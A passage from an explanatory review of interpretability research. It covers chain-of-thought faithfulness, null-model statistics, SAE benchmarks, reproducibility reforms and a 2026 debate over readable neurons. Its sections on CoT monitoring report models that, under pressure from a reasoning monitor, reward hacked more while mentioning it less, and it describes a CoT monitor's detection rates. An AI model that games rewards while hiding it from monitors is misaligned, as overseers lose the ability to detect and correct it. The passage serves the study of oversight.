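| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
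| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions, most of which it could answer without the reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Accuracy gains are therefore a poor guide to how much the answers depend on the written steps.

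Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning might help for reasons other than its apparent meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

A changed answer shows that the model used the text, which is necessary but not sufficient for the text to explain the answer. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that already knows the answer may still describe its reasons correctly. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, and concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. But larger models get more questions right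 without writing anything, so their answers change less often whether or not their written reasoning is accurate. A later replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, makes this objection in its title.

### Fast tests, slow correction

Lanham and colleagues published these tests in July 2023, 18 months after Wei and colleagues introduced the method. Saliency maps had been in use for about five years before the randomization test, and attention heatmaps for about four before the dispute of 2019. One reason the tests of written reasoning came sooner is that they are easy to run. The question, the reasoning and the answer are all text, so a researcher can edit a prompt and count the answers without retraining the model or having access to its weights. The questions come from standard multiple-choice tests. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025), a single-author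 paper, reports more than 9,000 test cases with hints. Another reason is that researchers in 2023 could use existing vocabulary. Lanham and colleagues took their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg.

The early tests did not stop the misreading. For the 2025 version of their review, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify the most relevant passages of each paper. By this classification, 24.4% of the papers used chain of thought in a model or dataset and presented it as making the system interpretable. The monthly share of papers making any such claim varied between 17% and 37%, with no clear decline.

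The researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83%. Their prompt began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable and that some papers "still" say it is. This may have encouraged GPT-4o to flag papers for making that claim, though the rate of false positives in the hand check was only 5%. Calling a system interpretable can also mean merely that people can follow its output.

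The 2026 version deals with this last problem by sorting the same kind of sample into five levels, from no claim to claims about safety. It counts 21.7% of papers as depending on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation, for example because they diagnose a model's errors by reading it. The share was 14 of 35 (40%) for medical papers and 14 of 37 (38%) for papers on autonomous vehicles. The first version gave 63% for autonomous vehicles, so the figures for single fields are rough. The overall figure of about a fifth seems more reliable.

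### When the task needs the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests count incomplete accounts as false ones. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any readable description has to leave most of them out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. Giving the models more computation raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

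They also found that an unmentioned hint can act through the written steps. For example, a hint that favours B might lead the model to write more about B's merits, and that text might then lead it to choose B. The reasoning would help cause the answer without ever mentioning the hint. This is a good argument against calling such text irrelevant, but it is less reassuring to someone checking for bias, who needs to know about the hint itself, just as the people judging the bail model in the earlier experiment needed to know that it used race.

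The best evidence for the usefulness of written reasoning comes from tasks that a model can't do without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated an Anthropic hint test with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The original clues, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. METR wrote 131 clues, some requiring several steps to decode, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models got wrong on their own. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

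METR counted a chain of thought as a failure only if it neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. It found three plausible failures among 21,272 runs in which the model had to reason in writing to decode the clue. Under this generous standard, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" passes if it writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clue was complex.

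The generous standard may be enough for monitoring. METR gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. This monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well with trivial clues, since a solution that appears without any working is suspicious even if the reasoning doesn't mention its source. The false alarms would matter more in practice, where bad behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case it caught. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

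### Training pressure on the reasoning

Written reasoning can also become less informative during training. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

Google looked for this effect in one of its existing training runs, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so could influence it. The researchers measured reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more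 common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have concluded that hacking was in decline. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned therefore fell from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning some of them. The first run was small and not part of any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

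## How the field changed its checking, 2017–2026

The random-weights test for saliency maps, the random tags for probes and the planted hints for written reasoning each began as a check on one method that was already popular. Since about 2017, researchers have also tried to make checking routine by borrowing tests from statistics, building networks whose workings they know in advance, setting up places to publish failed results, and asking authors to state beforehand what would count against their claims.

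### A statistical test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues released in December 2025, turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. (It later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.) The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. Next, the researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights and repeats the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe. The p-value is

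p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on 20 random copies score between 68% and 76%, with an average of 72%. No copy reaches 80%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If two copies had reached 80%, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14. The probe on the trained network scores 30 points above guessing, but only 8 points above the average for the random copies.

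Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the trained network as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. Twenty copies are therefore enough for a single test but not for many. BERT has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests each one with the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 copies. The copies need no training, so using that many is still practical for small models.

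Méloux and colleagues had already shown that a probe can find sentiment in a BERT with random weights. They then ran the full test with 100 random copies and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, so a comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that every layer had learned something about sentiment. But no probe did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because each probe used only the average of a sentence's activations and may have been too weak to find what BERT adds to the words themselves.

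For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers still carry the information, but much of it comes from the word vectors. A third experiment used Pythia, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the last layer of the random copies explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more of the variation than the random ones, so training added some information about geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

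### What a random network can't catch

The paper itself calls beating a random network "a low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could raise a score. Deceptive texts are often about money, for example, so a probe for deception might beat the random copies just because the trained model represents topics better. The half-trained or partly randomized copies described earlier are a harder comparison. Researchers can also check whether a result depends on individual neurons by rotating the activations, which preserves the information but mixes the neurons' values together.

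Some failures need a different remedy altogether. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds:

| Failure | An example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | "Active" voxels in a dead salmon | Corrections for multiple tests, repeats with new data and new random starts |
| Misspecification | A single direction offered for a concept that has none | Reporting how badly even the best explanation of that type fits |
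| Non-identifiability | 85 circuits in one small network that all compute XOR | More varied interventions, or reporting every explanation that fits |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Phrase boundaries that a probe can read but BERT hardly uses | Null models and tests of use |

Méloux and colleagues consider the third problem the deepest and give a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B are interchangeable.

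Interventions can rule out the incomplete circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The researcher knew which neurons to change here, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where backup components may become active only in some contexts.

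The paper recommends that authors state which behaviour they are explaining and on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should then report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained, whether others fit equally well, how much the result varies, which null models it outperformed, and whether the claim is about prediction or cause. Authors don't have to use the paper's notation, and a careful experimental scientist would report most of this anyway. The case for these steps rests on the re-analyses above and the field's past failures, not on evidence that papers following them are right more often.

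### Networks with a known answer

A more demanding check is to run a method on a network whose workings the researcher already knows. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes such networks by compiling a short program into transformer weights, so the researcher knows which part of the network performs each step. But these weights are compiled rather than trained, and they look quite unlike those of an ordinary network.

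*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers meant to be closer to real networks. They are trained to follow known circuits, most of them from Tracr. During training, the researchers swapped activations between two inputs at the place assigned to a step of the program, and rewarded the network if its output changed as the program's would. Because this alone failed to produce networks that correctly implemented the circuits, the researchers also penalized effects from parts outside the circuit.

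The researchers then compared methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that don't matter to the output, was substantially better than two versions of an older method, subnetwork probing. It was statistically indistinguishable from a method that uses integrated gradients to estimate the effects of removing connections. If the researchers hadn't known the correct circuits, they could have compared only how well each circuit reproduced the network's behaviour, which a wrong circuit can also do.

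*InterpBench* calls its models a "worst-case analysis" because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one job won't give faithful results on a large language model. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, though it could also be due to the unusual way the researchers trained these networks.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets and compared it with a hand-written specification. The specification needed three attention heads and 15 neurons, but in the trained network, ACDC kept six of the eight heads, and all 256 neurons in each layer were in use. A learned solution can therefore differ greatly from a hand-written one, and a method that finds three-head circuits in compiled networks may find little in a network like this.

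Researchers can also train a known behaviour into a real language model and see which methods detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the result depends strongly on the training method. A high detection rate may therefore reflect how the behaviour was trained in, and it would be risky to expect the same rate for a behaviour that arose by accident.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, tests whether methods can locate circuits, or the steps of a proposed algorithm, mostly in language models that people actually use rather than in models with planted answers. Nobody knows the complete right answer for the models in use, so MIB has to score methods on them by interventions, and the scores share the weaknesses of interventions.

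### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by making artificial activations from a mix of known features, then checking whether the SAE recovers those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran this test on four leading designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore do well on reconstruction, which the field had long used to measure progress, and still miss nearly all the features.

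They also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. The partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Metrics that barely separate trained SAEs from partly random ones aren't much use for choosing between two trained SAEs.

Yet this is how researchers use such metrics. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, combines several of them, and a new design often makes its case with a small improvement in score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests. He started by running each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can tell them apart with 95% confidence:

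| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one probe but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score. A more serious problem was that, with the 500 most relevant features removed, scores on the last two tests fell as the SAE trained, so anyone who trusted them would conclude that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

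He then compared four variants of one design, training each from three random starts. On many tests, a different variant won from each start. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Rankings from different tests broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was 0.08 for the similar variants. A team that tries several variants and publishes the highest score could easily be reporting a chance result, even if it didn't intend to game the benchmark.

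The most reliable test used 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study of SAE probes, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

Part of the audit used a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, some of which can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is. This is more realistic than independent features, but it still assumes that activations are sums of sparse features, which remains in doubt for real models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), another study of SAEs on synthetic data, calls its own figures "a calibration point for the easy case". All such scores seem best read this way. They can rule out a bad method, but a score of 0.9 on a synthetic model does not predict how well the method will work on Claude or Gemini.

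### Where to publish a refutation

A check does little good if nobody hears about the result. In 2018, Joelle Pineau launched a challenge at ICLR, another leading conference, that invited researchers to repeat published experiments. In 2019, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) ran a wider reproducibility programme that included a code-sharing policy and a checklist of experimental details for authors. From 2020, workshops such as *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* invited papers about sensible ideas that had failed.

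NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a blog post on the history of the reproducibility challenge, acknowledges that the field's usual emphasis on novelty leaves reproducibility work with little reward. To raise the challenge's status, the organisers moved its papers to an established journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in 2023 and held a separate conference at Princeton in 2025.

In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences had no proper way to correct an accepted paper. Conferences rarely attach corrections and can't compel authors to withdraw, and reviewers have only a few weeks to find deep flaws. Critics end up publishing on blogs and social media, where a large following can matter more than a good argument. One peer-reviewed critique, published in the online journal *Distill*,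 had received 2% as many citations as the famous paper it criticized.

One case closely resembles the history of the cat neuron. Several prominent papers reported that networks trained to track their own position developed representations like those in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and others later found that the researchers had built these patterns in through subtle design choices, and that the task alone did not produce them.

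Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of their examples are disputes in which they were the critics. But their reason for rejecting the name "Reproducibility" matters a great deal for interpretability. A result can be reproducible even when the explanation of it is wrong. For example, anyone can reproduce a guided backpropagation map, but people misinterpreted these maps.

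Their proposal appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. By December 2026, no major conference seems to have opened a track under the name they wanted. NeurIPS instead made the reproducibility challenge an official track for 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The track is open to failed reproductions and to studies of whether a result holds in new settings. Papers must first pass review at the journal, and they appear in its proceedings, not the conference's. They must also concern work published since 2025, which excludes most of the explanations researchers have kept citing for years.

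A second NeurIPS track, for evaluations and datasets, invites negative results and critical analyses. Together, the two tracks cover much of what Schaeffer and colleagues asked for, but neither is clearly meant for a paper arguing that a sound experiment doesn't support the explanation drawn from it. Such a paper can still be submitted to the main conference, which accepted the paper introducing the randomization test for saliency maps in 2018. That paper offered a new test as well as a criticism, which probably made it easier to accept. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, so it is too early to say how much attention the new track will attract.

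Coding agents have made it much easier to repeat experiments. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, two companies that host AI research, organised an attempt to reproduce the main claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Volunteers assigned papers to their agents, and an automated judge checked the logs. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and at least one as false or contested in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

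The other 88% weren't necessarily wrong, since many papers lacked the necessary code or data and many of the agents' tests were smaller than the originals. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. The effort shows that checking thousands of numerical claims is now practical, but an agent that faithfully repeats an experiment will also repeat its flaws, such as a missing comparison with a random network.

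### Thresholds set in advance

Under other reforms, researchers commit to testable predictions before they see their results. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to state which outcome would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. In 2026, Lee and colleagues argued more specifically that researchers who claim a feature causes a behaviour should be able to identify a stable unit, predict what changing it will do, and say what result would count as failure. They argue that many current claims fall short of this standard because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs.

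McCann set numerical limits before analysing his bracket-tracking network. His account of the network had to match its outputs to within 0.0001 on a standard measure of difference, and match its weights closely. It also had to predict the effects of changing or removing each component, with a correlation above 0.99. The difference in outputs was 1.74 times the limit, and he reported this as a failure.

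The other three limits show how a threshold can mislead. McCann had planned to use a single gradient to predict the effect of changing a component. Across five networks, the correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below 0.99. He switched to integrated gradients, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. But the completeness axiom guarantees that integrated gradients add up to the measured difference, apart from rounding, so this test could no longer fail. The weights also matched automatically, because he built his final account of the network from the network's own weights.

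McCann says all this openly. The real test was applying the account of one network to others trained separately on the same task. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, and this failure led him to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks can compute the same thing in coordinates that differ by a rotation. If he hadn't fixed a threshold in advance, he might have called 0.6 "a good match" and stopped there. Such a threshold makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, but readers still have to ask whether the test could have failed.

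### A checklist, and the case against strictness

In July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues proposed five questions for any paper on explaining models:

1. Does it define precisely what it wants to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test whether the explanation is faithful, with a test that suits the stated aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, beyond a vague promise such as "helps trust"?
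5. Has it tested the explanation with people, on the task in question?

They say that each of these is achievable, though perhaps not all in one paper. In their 2026 survey, which gives a rough idea of current habits, 38.2% of respondents had used sanity checks on their explanations, so the idea has spread well beyond the people who proposed it. More of them, 44.1%, had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible. The same share said that not knowing how to check an explanation was a difficulty. Only 11.8% had run a user study. A checklist could help, but authors can tick boxes without much thought, and no trial has yet compared papers written with and without this one.

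Some researchers, including Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Reblitz-Richardson, have adopted a simpler norm of publishing their own failures. These reports are unusually informative because the researchers knew which results had looked promising and why they later failed. Reporting failures is easier for an established laboratory than for a student who needs a publication, which is a good argument for venues that reward such reports.

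The most serious objection to these rules is that they could stifle a young field. If current methods are mostly broken, writing careful standards for them may waste time, and quickly trying many new ideas might work better. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that clear goals and tests would apply to future methods too. They don't ask anyone to stop inventing methods, and they criticize methods presented as useful to someone rather than basic research on how networks work.

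*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This is sensible, since a researcher browsing through neurons shouldn't need a p-value for each one. But researchers rarely keep treating exploratory findings as only hypotheses, as the heavy spending on SAEs after Olah and colleagues' speculative article showed.

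## The dispute of late 2026 over whether single neurons are readable

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped supply the early evidence for that belief. On 15 October 2026, he withdrew his support for it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

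His conclusion went against the usual view, but it had some precedent. As late as August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) had described each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on the context. But in January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that describing a computation takes no more neurons than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues used this to trace circuits made of ordinary neurons.

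### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used optimized images to rule out the idea that neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 detected a shape shared by cats and cars. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Cammarata now blames the optimization procedure, which he thinks took shortcuts to reach a high activation. The training pictures included many cats and dogs, so parts of animals appeared in the optimized images whether or not the neuron detected animals.

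He therefore constrained the procedure to stay close to the way real photographs activate the neuron. He also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. He concluded that it detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The V-shape hypothesis is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts the neuron's response to things that are neither. It also needs a stricter test than a list of pictures that fit, since annotators in the BERT study found convincing patterns even for random directions. Researchers could test the neuron with synthetic Vs, as they had tested the curve detectors with synthetic curves, or with photographs of cats in which no V is visible. The hypothesis also has to explain the response to cat legs, which were on the original list.

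The other case from 2020 was the car detector that fed several dog neurons, the original example of superposition. Cammarata's team traced the gradients through this circuit and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Optimized images had shown dogs because the training data has far more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front also activates these neurons, which pass the signal to the parts of the network that recognise cars and dogs.

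The original reading is right only if some later layer recovers "car" from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later layer does. He also writes that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. Six years is a long time to go without another example, although many researchers spent those years on SAEs and may not have looked. The toy networks of 2022 still show that superposition can happen. If Cammarata is right, the field has lost its best-known example of superposition in a network that wasn't built to produce it.

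### InceptionV1 with better architecture and fewer neurons

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the least interpretable, with almost no neurons a person could understand. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible throughout. A smaller network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for different kinds of car.

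雷峰网 describes a harsher version of this test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. He found ten legible neurons that each responded to a broader range of features, whereas superposition would predict that each would respond to a jumble of things. One neuron responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

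These are good experiments because they could easily have come out the other way. Their weakness is that people who already had a hypothesis judged what counted as "legible". The 99 to 100% figure also applies to an improved network. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again, so he needed another explanation for messy neurons like those.

### Neurons that grow branches

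He calls his explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then comes to respond to related things. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

The "iy" example is convincing because each step is short and the order makes sense. Longer chains are less convincing. 雷峰网 describes one in which a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Given enough steps, a person could connect almost any two things after the fact. Researchers can test the idea by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the intermediate steps came first.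 Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A useful control would be to ask people for equally plausible chains between concepts paired at random.

### Positive and negative poles

The essay's most quoted figure concerns poles. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two totals:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the neuron's input vector, and g and u are weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so SiLU(g · x) acts as a gate on u · x that is nearly shut when g · x is strongly negative. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. The neuron can therefore have a strong positive or a strong negative activation, and each sign is a pole. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and an unrelated thing when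 it is negative has one job at each pole.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so the two figures don't measure how much any one of them improved.

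### Enthusiasm, doubts and talks with OpenAI

The essay spread quickly. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. *MIT Technology Review* covered it on 19 October and also asked sceptics. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that article by Newsroom America, gives their objections in paraphrase:

- Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability against its critics a year earlier, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier.
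- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but not a significant change to the big picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, although they sound incompatible. A label for each neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, just as a person can know what every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits anyone to. Cammarata partly agrees. He told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

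Goodfire was also in the business news, though this has no bearing on whether the essay is right. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards.

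### Goodfire's measurements

Potts's description of the essay as a hunch became less accurate on 10 November, when *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on one newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they kept the most strongly active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct next word by about 6% on a typical word. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, and a researcher can ignore most of the weak ones without making the average prediction much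 worse. But as Bushnaq warned about SAEs, a small rise in average loss could hide the removal of something rare and important.

Next, they grouped each neuron's activations by role, based on which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they represent more than one thing, which is a more careful claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

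Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

| Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron will be active in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token, after ablating the real ones | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage |
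| Write a text that activates it strongly | Stronger than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is the least impressive of these figures because random text is an easy comparison. Even the description "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison, much like the groups of similar features in Anthropic's test.

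The simulation is a much better test, because a vague description would produce activations in the wrong places and leave the damage unrepaired. But the simulation covers only strong activations, and the 73% is a share of the best possible repair, not of the total damage. The third test shows that the descriptions can predict new cases, though the text that activates a neuron most may be as unrepresentative of its usual activity as the grey square was of the imaginary noise detector's.

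The analysis of modes also includes random-direction baselines, which replace single neurons with mixtures of neurons. This is the right control, given how well random directions did in the BERT study. The main figures in the paper's abstract don't include these baselines, so they can't show by themselves that a neuron is a better unit than an arbitrary mixture.

Four days later, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), praising the work but asking which prompts and documents it was based on. People want interpretability mostly for surprising behaviour, so an explanation should work on unusual inputs and reveal more than reading the prompt would. The blogger suggested testing nonsense text, jailbreaks, the special instructions that companies train models to follow, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.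 These suggestions are sensible and worth taking seriously, because the BERT neuron had three meanings in three collections of text.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's job can also mean its effect instead of its cause. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, took this approach in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. (Anthropic is also a backer of Goodfire, so this was research from outside the company, but not from an entirely unconnected one.)

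An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. At an activation of −5.7, for example, it adds −5.7w. Because the neuron adds a multiple of the same vector whatever activated it, a researcher can study how that vector affects the rest of the model.

One neuron in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds "John", through its negative pole. The software is John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a typical polysemantic one, and an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention the name.

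Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the earlier finding that editing one layer gives little evidence about where a model stores a fact.

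The 1% is encouraging, but it depends on the tool used to read each vector and on what counted as unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports practical results that avoid some of this difficulty because they can be scored against other methods. Neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple search were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers at detection, and unlike neurons they need a second network.

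### Superposition somewhere else

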